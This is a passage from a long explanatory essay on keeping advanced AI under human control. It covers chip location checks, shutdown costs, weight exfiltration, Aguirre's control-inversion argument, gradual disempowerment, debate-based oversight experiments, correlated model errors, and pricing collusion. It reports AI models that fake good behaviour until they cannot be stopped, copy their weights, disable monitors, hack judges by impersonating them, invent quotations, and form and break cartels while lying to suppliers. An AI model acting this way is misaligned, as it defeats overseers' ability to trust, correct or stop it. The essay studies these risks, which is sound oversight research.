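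One remedy is to have chips prove where they are. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. However, a smuggler who managed to extract the key could put it in another device near the server.

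Engineers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, as Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours such a system over other ways of tracking chips remotely. It says the checks should generate leads for inspectors and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It proposes that inspectors follow up the leads in person and that a certified third party run the servers.

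CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip is in Southeast Asia rather than Beijing, but not to identify the building or reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

US law did not yet require these checks in mid-November 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips. A House committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported on 12 November that the bill was still under consideration for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had privately told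 him "yeah, of course we can do this", but Nvidia's trade association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible".

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require foreign cloud companies that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. It gave no start date. The tool already covered over 100,000 GPUs in data centres, fewer than half the number in Colossus 1.

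Remote disabling has less political support than tracking. Foster originally wanted chips not to start without a valid licence, Reuters reported before he introduced his proposal. A designer could write firmware that checks for a signed permit each time the chip starts, and a regulator could then disable the chip by not renewing the permit. But anyone who stole the signing key could disable chips too, perhaps in hospitals or an ally's army. Nvidia's slogan on the matter includes "No kill switches", and the bill's supporters agree. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill expressly rules out requiring one.

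According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would give the Commerce Department a year to study the stronger measures of tamper prevention and workload verification (checking what kind of computing a chip is doing). The department could then require additional mechanisms within two years.

A location check also can't show who is using a chip. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass every location check. The Commerce Department had responded on 16 November with a rule on remote access, which Faisal describes. A foreign data centre now needs a US licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing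 performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 on the scale that US export rules have used, so the limit would be roughly 760 H100s.

All these measures concern where the chips are, who uses them and how much computing they do. A licensed American company could run a misaligned model on registered chips in Texas without breaking any of these rules. Workload verification might show that the chips were running a model rather than training one, but helping a doctor and planning a break-in involve the same kinds of arithmetic. Control over compute can keep a dangerous developer from training a model, but once an approved developer has trained one, someone still has to notice what it is doing and decide whether to stop it.

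### The limits of the off switch

An owner who can cut the power still needs a reason to do it. Suppose a shutdown would cost *C*, and the AI will otherwise cause harm *H* with probability *p*. To minimize expected losses, the owner should switch it off when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the shutdown costs $100 million and the harm would be $10 billion, any probability above 1% is enough. A misaligned AI that expects this can avoid suspicion by behaving well until the owner can no longer stop it.

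The more people depend on the system, the more certain of danger the owner must be to justify shutting it down. If hospitals and payment networks rely on it, a shutdown might cost $5 billion, and the owner would have to be more than 50% sure of the danger to justify it. SpaceX has a milder version of this problem, since it would lose $15 billion a year by evicting Anthropic. An owner can reduce the cost of a shutdown by keeping an older model as a backup and practising the switch to it. A short pause may also cost very little, because the model can resume later from its saved weights. But a backup costs money every day, and a company that has never needed one will be tempted to go without it.

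The owner must also act in time. Suppose a thousand agents each take one step every two seconds, and an engineer needs ten minutes to read an alert and decide what to do. The agents will have taken 300,000 steps by then. Most attacks would presumably take longer than ten minutes. An automatic alarm could react much sooner, but whoever sets it has to predict what an attack will look like.

Cutting the power is also of little use if someone has already copied the weights elsewhere. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. Sending a complete copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, it would take nearly twelve days. That could give the owner a real chance to notice the theft, though a popular model may need to send out more legitimate traffic than the limit allows.

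A stolen copy still needs somewhere to run. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could barely hold a terabyte of weights, and a working system would need somewhat more. Colossus 1 has about 17,000 times as many chips as that minimum. A copy on a handful of rented machines could do far less work than the original in a large data centre, and might have trouble paying for the machines. But the original owner could not switch it off directly, and would have to find it before trying to stop it.

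### Aguirre's slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks that an off switch would not give people control of superintelligent AI even if it worked mechanically. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he treats control as meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Owning the chips matters mostly for the ability to shut it down.

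He then argues that control is adversarial. A system with its own goals has a reason to resist human attempts to restrict or change them. Its overseers would be competing against something faster and better at strategy, so he expects them to lose eventually, whatever restrictions they started with.

Aguirre argues that people would lose control of even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, because it would think much faster and more deeply than they do. He compares its human overseer to a chief executive who lives far more slowly than the company's staff.

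Suppose the staff work fifty times as fast as the chief executive. During one of her eight-hour days, each of them does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. If she spends an hour in a meeting, they wait more than a working week for the result. They want to carry out her wishes, but customers and rivals will not wait, so the staff begin to decide routine matters without her, and soon they have to decide important ones too. They summarise months of events on a page and offer her two or three options that they have chosen. She can reject them all, but by the time she has thought of another, the situation has changed. The staff now run the company, even though she is still chief executive and nobody has disobeyed her.

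Finally, Aguirre argues that the conditions under which companies develop AI will make all this worse. Developers are racing each other, and a company that delegates more to AI can save money and time. He adds that AI systems might spread on their own, and that existing ones have already strategically deceived people and resisted shutdown. He concludes that superintelligent AI would absorb power instead of giving it to the people who built it.

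The comparison strongly suggests that the chief executive could not manage the company's daily affairs, but she might still keep some control. She could forbid certain actions in advance, or order the staff to stop and wait whenever they reached a certain kind of decision. An AI's speed depends on its compute, so the owner of its chips, unlike the chief executive, could also reduce the ratio from fifty to five by giving it fewer chips or making it pause between steps. But a rival that kept the higher speed would get far more done, so owners who want to slow their AIs down would probably need an agreement with other owners or a law that bound them all.

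People might also be content with less than control. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Aguirre distinguishes an AI that is safe from one that is under control. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children do not control them. A chief executive, by contrast, can give orders to employees who disagree with her about almost everything. An AI that looked after people as a parent does could be good for them, but it would not support the claim that whoever owns the computers has final control.

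### Owners who keep title but stop deciding

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this concern from one company to a whole society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose their influence through many small, sensible steps, without any AI seizing power. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting or deciding what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Like Trammell and Ho, they worry that this dependence will fade as AI replaces human work.

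Competition also pushes owners to hand decisions to AI, because an owner who insists on approving each one has higher costs and loses business to those who delegate. Owners who delegate may keep full legal ownership while understanding less and less of what their companies do. The same can happen in a ministry that relies on AI to draft its policies.

Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors expect the damage to spread between the economy, politics and the media, so people may not be able to use one to correct another. AI-run companies could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media could persuade voters to accept those laws.

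An owner who notices this could in principle take decisions back. Nobody has broken a contract or locked the owner out. But if the staff who used to make those decisions left years ago, the owner would have to choose between the AI's judgment and no informed judgment. The owner could still switch the AI off, but doing so would become more disruptive with each further decision delegated to it.

### Do owners already direct people who know more?

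One reply is that people without expert knowledge direct experts all the time. Health ministers oversee surgeons, and airline shareholders employ pilots whose work they could not do. If superior knowledge were enough to overturn ownership, engineers would already have taken over most of the companies they work for.

This reply does refute the idea that an owner must understand every decision to stay in charge. An airline's owners can see whether the planes arrive safely, hire independent inspectors, and dismiss a pilot, who cannot copy himself and start another airline. Courts can punish a surgeon who harms patients on purpose. Pilots and surgeons also have lives outside work, and most share the ordinary human aversion to killing.

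With current AI, owners can test whether software runs, replace one model with another, ask a competing model for a second opinion, and examine a sample of decisions. If 2% of an AI's decisions work against the owner, an auditor who examines 100 at random and recognises every bad one has an 87% chance of finding at least one. That chance falls to 18% if the auditor recognises only one bad decision in ten. When the decisions come from experts of roughly human ability, owners can improve those odds by hiring other experts, but no human would understand a superintelligence's work equally well.

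Auditing is also a poor defence against an AI that behaves well in every decision except one. Auditors have many chances to catch an accountant who steals a little each month, but almost none to catch an AI that waits for a single opportunity to copy its weights or disable its monitors. The analogy with experts is therefore most convincing for an AI that does many separate tasks with visible results and could not survive the owner's discovery of a betrayal, and much less convincing for one that needs to succeed only once.

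### Data centres as targets

Even an owner with complete control over its AI might not be able to protect the building that houses it from a hostile state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would see a rival that was close to superintelligence as a threat to its own survival, because the rival might use the AI to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it.

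Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state threatened by a rival's AI project to sabotage it. The state could begin by spying on the developers, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil their training runs. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's power plants and cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. Since each great power could do this to the others, none could safely race ahead alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

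Compute is easy to attack for the same reasons that it is easy to govern. A 300-megawatt site is hard to conceal and may take years to replace. But a rival's threat to attack works only if the rival can tell when a project has become dangerous. A project might become dangerous through a better algorithm, which satellite images would not show, or it might spread its training over many smaller sites. The rival would also have to believe that its target would not retaliate with a larger attack. And after a strike on a data centre, the developers could still load any weights they had backed up elsewhere onto other chips.

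## Experiments in which AIs argue before a weaker judge

People must know that an AI has become dangerous before they cut its power or bomb its data centre, but its work may be too complicated for them to judge. Supporters of debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge and only the winner gets a reward, hope that a second AI can point out what people would miss. Researchers have studied debate more than any other way of setting AIs against each other.

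Debate is a constant-sum game, so no deal over the score can benefit both debaters, even if they play repeatedly. Irving and colleagues point out that remembering earlier debates does not change the best way to play, unlike in many repeated games, where players can trade favours. If each debater deliberately loses one debate to the other, each wins one out of two, which evenly matched debaters could expect anyway.

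But suppose the debaters also want something outside the game. Each gets 1 for winning and 10 if the judge approves a plan with a hidden flaw. A debater that exposes the flaw wins and gets 1. A debater that stays silent and loses still gets 10 if the judge approves the plan, so silence is better on average when approval is more than 10% likely.

The score can also stop being constant-sum. Irving and his co-authors worried that a very capable debater might hack the computer running the debate so that both sides won forever. Developers could cause a similar problem by rewarding both debaters for honesty. Since nobody can define honesty in advance, the two could agree on lies that sounded consistent.

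### Human and AI judges in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people who start with the wrong idea. They recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of about 100 words.

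Judges who read a debate chose the right answer 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% beforehand. In a comparison group, each judge questioned a single AI that defended one assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. Those judges' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Debate therefore moved judges towards the right answer, but their final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

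An owner could improve on this by choosing which verdicts to trust. Among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

AI judges benefited less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which was almost certainly not chance. The larger models had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers. The results are still unwelcome for developers, who would like AI judges to decide most debates because human judges are slow and expensive.

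Arguments can also persuade people for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about which suspect had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

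Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. The effects might also partly cancel if both debaters used the same tricks. But a superintelligent debater would presumably know better tricks, and some might suit honest arguments less well.

### Training the debaters to win

The debaters in these two studies argued because they were instructed to and received no reward, so the studies tested the judges, not the incentive that is supposed to keep the debaters opposed to each other. By contrast, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to win. The model played both sides. As the solver, it answered a hard mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argued that the answer was wrong.

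A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If the solver won six of the eight verdicts, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure how well the debate training worked.

A solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and 72.6%.

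Two percentage points is a small improvement, but the stability may matter more. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so does not know when to stop training. Debate reduces the accuracy lost by training for too long.

The experiment also bears on the fear that copies of one model will side with each other. The solver and critic had the same weights, but training made them opponents. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In another version, the solver was instructed to give wrong answers on purpose. It learned to ignore those instructions during training and reached about the same peak accuracy as in the earlier version.

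These results count against the idea that similar models will cooperate whatever their developers reward. They are much less informative about a model with a goal of its own. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, and Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild. A model that had a goal outside the game, and could detect when it was being trained, might compete during training and collude later.

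Competition didn't make the critic honest either. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every exchange by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by allowing it almost no room to reason, the critic invented quotations from the solver's answer. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. To prevent this, they limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also leaves an honest critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

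### What the judge is allowed to see

Researchers do not yet have AI debaters that are superhuman on every kind of question, so many have imitated the gap in ability between debater and judge by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. Irving and his co-authors did this in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. The two debaters saw the whole picture and made competing claims about which digit it showed. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a simple image classifier.

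The judge, a classifier, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. Part of this gain came from the judge having to choose between two digits instead of ten. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one, the honest side won 74.4% of the time. The debaters were search programs that looked for winning moves, so they could not have had goals outside the game.

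Later experiments used long passages of text. In early trials, people debated a passage for one or two turns, which did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) let debaters quote from a passage hidden from the judge, who could respond between turns. In this setup, debate worked better than a single adviser. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges did even better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

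The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage, which suggests that the debaters had helped partly by finding relevant quotations. That help is useful, but a judge can accept a genuine quotation without understanding how the debater found it. A superintelligence would have an advantage in its reasoning as well as in what it had read, and its reasoning would be harder for a judge to check.

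In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore hid no information from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In one of those three pairings, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while the stronger model solved 62.5%.

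In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad. Those judges also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Where debate did help, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

This is encouraging for people who want AIs to review each other's work, since a single independent critique takes fewer resources than a full debate. However, the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and both models could win, so the game was not constant-sum. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use a good critic's help, but it did not test whether a reward would keep the critic from siding with the proposer.

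Some weak judges may do better when the AIs cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than it did with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Checking an agreed line of reasoning was apparently easier for the weakest judge than choosing between two clever arguments. But this format also makes it easier for AIs to deceive the judge by agreeing on a lie.

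### Complicated arguments and larger gaps

Even when debaters compete as hard as they can, the judge may end up with the wrong answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* gives the example of a claim that is true only if each of many facts is true. The honest side has to establish them all, and if the debate ends first, the other side can win by keeping quiet. A dishonest debater can also raise a problem that sounds serious and takes several turns to explain away, and the judge may run out of patience first.

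A dishonest debater can also split an easy question into many hard ones. Its honest opponent may know that a hundred-step argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it and lose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules to deal with this. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true.

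For example, the estimator could give each of the hundred steps a 99% chance of being right. If the mistakes were independent, the whole argument would have only a 37% chance of being sound, and the estimator would have cast doubt on it without finding the flaw. The prover must choose a step and argue that the estimate for that step is too high or too low. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win against any incorrect argument by a dishonest prover. Guaranteeing that correct arguments also succeed requires a further assumption, roughly that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. The proof still assumes that the estimator tries to win.

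In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape an overseer. They rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above its opponent should win about 91% of the time. From the results, they estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

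| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge's estimated success rate is barely above the 50% that guessing would achieve. It is far higher than the rates for the other three games, but guessing would almost never work in those.

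The estimates come from curves fitted to the games, and they already assume that people use the overseers as well as possible. That can mean having a trusted model check a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step must succeed, so if each of three steps worked 90% of the time, the whole chain would work 73% of the time.

One finding was more favourable to debate. On a set of factual questions, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters did not make the judge's task harder, perhaps because each debater's extra skill went into answering the other's. But Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and they note that advanced ones might work together to deceive the judge. Debate experiments can measure how much honest opposition helps a weaker judge, but they cannot show that superintelligent debaters would oppose each other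 honestly, because the models tested have little to gain by refusing to.

### How different rival models are

A developer worried about collusion might use models from several companies, hoping they would not all miss the same thing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. In a second set, where most questions had ten options, such pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

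Models from the same company made more similar errors, but buying from different companies did not guarantee varied errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors were independent. If they match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, a basic version of the measure gives them 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses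 the probability each model gives to each option. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

AI judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them, as Goel and colleagues found when they asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The bias remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. They did not show that similarity caused it, but a developer who used such a judge in a debate might reward the debater that made the same mistakes as the judge.

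The protection that a large group of AIs provides depends on informants acting independently, and these findings weaken that assumption. However, the studies measured mistakes on tests, not willingness to inform. Two models that overlook the same flaws might still differ in whether they report a plot that both noticed.

Similar errors also make it harder to benefit from the models' disagreements. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. An owner who followed the majority would often overrule a lone correct model, but could benefit from it by investigating every disagreement.

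Discussion can also lead a model in the minority to give up a right answer. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a topic and had them discuss a debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion improved the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not help the panels of copies.

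## Experiments and market data on AIs that cooperate instead of competing

Models that overlook the same errors can fail to check each other even if they aren't colluding. Economists have studied a more deliberate kind of failure, in which rival sellers' pricing programs stop competing because they all earn more that way. This hurts customers but benefits the programs' owners, so it is not the collusion against owners that would ruin divide and conquer. Pricing experiments can show how well AIs coordinate, but not whether they would coordinate against their owners.

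### Programs that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Each seller was a program that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program kept a table with an entry for every price it could charge in every situation. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so 15 possible prices made 225 situations and 3,375 entries.

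The entry *Q*(*s*, *p*) is the program's estimate of all the profit it will earn, now and later, if it charges price *p* in situation *s*. After each round, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × (this round's profit + δ × the best entry for the next situation)

The number α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight later profit gets. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes picks a price at random, which it does less often over time. The two programs could not send each other messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

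Calvano and his co-authors compared the results with two benchmarks, competition and monopoly. At the competitive price, neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. For a product that cost 1 to make, this price was about 1.47, and each seller earned 0.22 a round. A monopolist controlling both sellers would have charged about 1.92 and earned 0.34 a round from each. The programs' profits usually ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. At 85%, each seller earned about 0.32 a round.

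The programs might have kept prices high only because they had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To test whether they had learned to cooperate, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. Economists expect human cartels to hold together through this kind of retaliation.

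A standard calculation shows when the threat of retaliation is enough to deter undercutting. Suppose *n* sellers share the monopoly profit equally, and any seller that undercuts takes all of it for one round and earns nothing afterwards. If each round's profit is worth δ times as much to a seller as the previous round's, undercutting gains a seller nothing if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. The minimum is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.95 for twenty. This fits Drexler's view that larger groups find it harder to collude. In the simulations, adding sellers weakened cooperation without ending it. The programs got 85% of the way to the monopoly profit with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

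The programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle on their strategies, which would take more than 2,000 years at one price change a day. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then compete against a rival it had not trained with. Cahyono (2026) notes in *Sticky Collusion* that Q-learning programs stop colluding in that situation.

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes findings that even simple pricing programs, including ones that never retaliate, can raise prices. A regulator therefore cannot conclude from high prices alone that sellers have reached an understanding. The owner of several AIs would likewise have trouble telling whether a suspicious silence among them meant they were colluding.

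### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a language model set each seller's prices, using its instructions, the record of past prices and sales, and notes it had written to itself. The models needed no long training in the market. They reached prices and profits above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, again without exchanging messages. The August 2026 version of the paper extends the result to auctions.

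Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices. All the models were told to maximise long-run profit, and none were told to collude. But some instructions also included the point that a seller usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. Models given these instructions charged lower prices, though still above the competitive level. An owner could therefore create or weaken something close to a cartel without realising that the wording mattered.

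Fish and her co-authors found that the models kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. The models may have picked this up from their training text, since people who write about business often warn against price wars. If so, they did not have to learn by trial and error that price cuts provoke retaliation, as the Q-learning programs did. They could start out as cautious about cutting prices as a human manager, and predict that the other model would be too.

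### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, so economists could look for the same effect among real customers. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that had abruptly started pricing in ways typical of software, such as changing prices more often. Most of the abrupt changes came at about the time the software spread.

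Stations that bought the software might also have differed from the others. For instance, a manager who expected margins to rise anyway might have been more willing to pay for it. To deal with this, the researchers used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters. A brand's stations are more likely to use the software if its headquarters adopts it, but headquarters is unlikely to base that decision on conditions on one street.

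In the 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors found that the software raised margins by 9% on average at stations with local competitors, but did not raise them at stations without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. A margin of 8 cents a litre would have become a little over 10 cents. They found the same pattern in later versions of the study.

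If the software had simply been better than people at judging what drivers would pay, it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. It raised them only where a competitor also used such software, which suggests that it weakened competition. Margins also took about a year to rise after both competing stations had adopted the software, as one might expect if the programs had to learn from each other.

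However, the researchers could not look inside the software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the work by two of the researchers, also discusses the possibility that rivals buy their software from one supplier, which then coordinates them. In that case, one decision-maker might be behind both prices, and no two AIs would have needed to cooperate. The study is good evidence that competition between programs can fail in a real market, but much weaker evidence of how it fails.

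### Cartels among vending machines

Researchers have since begun to put models from different makers in the same market, as in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has run such contests throughout 2026. In its simulation, each model receives $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has a year to make money by finding suppliers, negotiating by email and setting prices. Andon Labs tells each model that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year (*Vending-Bench 2*).

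In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Behaviour has varied considerably from one model to the next.

| Contest in 2026 | Competing models | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 persuaded the other three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water |
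| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then charged $2.14 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None of the models colluded |

In the February cartel, Opus 4.6 recruited a Google model and an OpenAI model as well as its own predecessor, according to Claude World. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, the company reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

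The July contest shows how such a deal can fail. The models knew that their competitors were AIs but not which ones, because each used a human pseudonym. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to an account quoted in Reece (2026), Sol promised that everyone would sell out at a profit in a couple of days if nobody charged less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately undercut them by a cent.

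Suppose customers bought 300 bottles a day and always chose the cheapest machine. If all three models charged $2.15, each would sell 100 bottles and make $65. If Sol alone cut its price to $2.14, it would sell all 300 and make $192. The real price cut had a similar effect on one competitor, Opus 5, whose water sales fell to zero overnight.

The models could also email their management, so any of them could have informed on the others. Sizov (2026) writes in a Ukrainian report, *Claude Opus 5 became "ruthless" running a vending machine*, that Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but told Sol it would not report the scheme, because it considered the move competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified. Management gave every complaint the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

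An owner who acted on Sol's complaint would have punished Opus 5 for copying what Sol had done first. Sol did inform on another AI, but only when it stood to gain, and it was trying to get the cartel's price enforced. Rewarding reports might well produce more of them without making them more useful to the owner.

According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Andon Labs counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, 2 by Sol and 1 by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3, which was still honoring the deal. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 broke the fewest agreements and finished with less than half as much as either competitor, although it may also have been worse at running a business.

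By September, the newest models had stopped fixing prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in the September contest, with an average balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three models still lied to suppliers.

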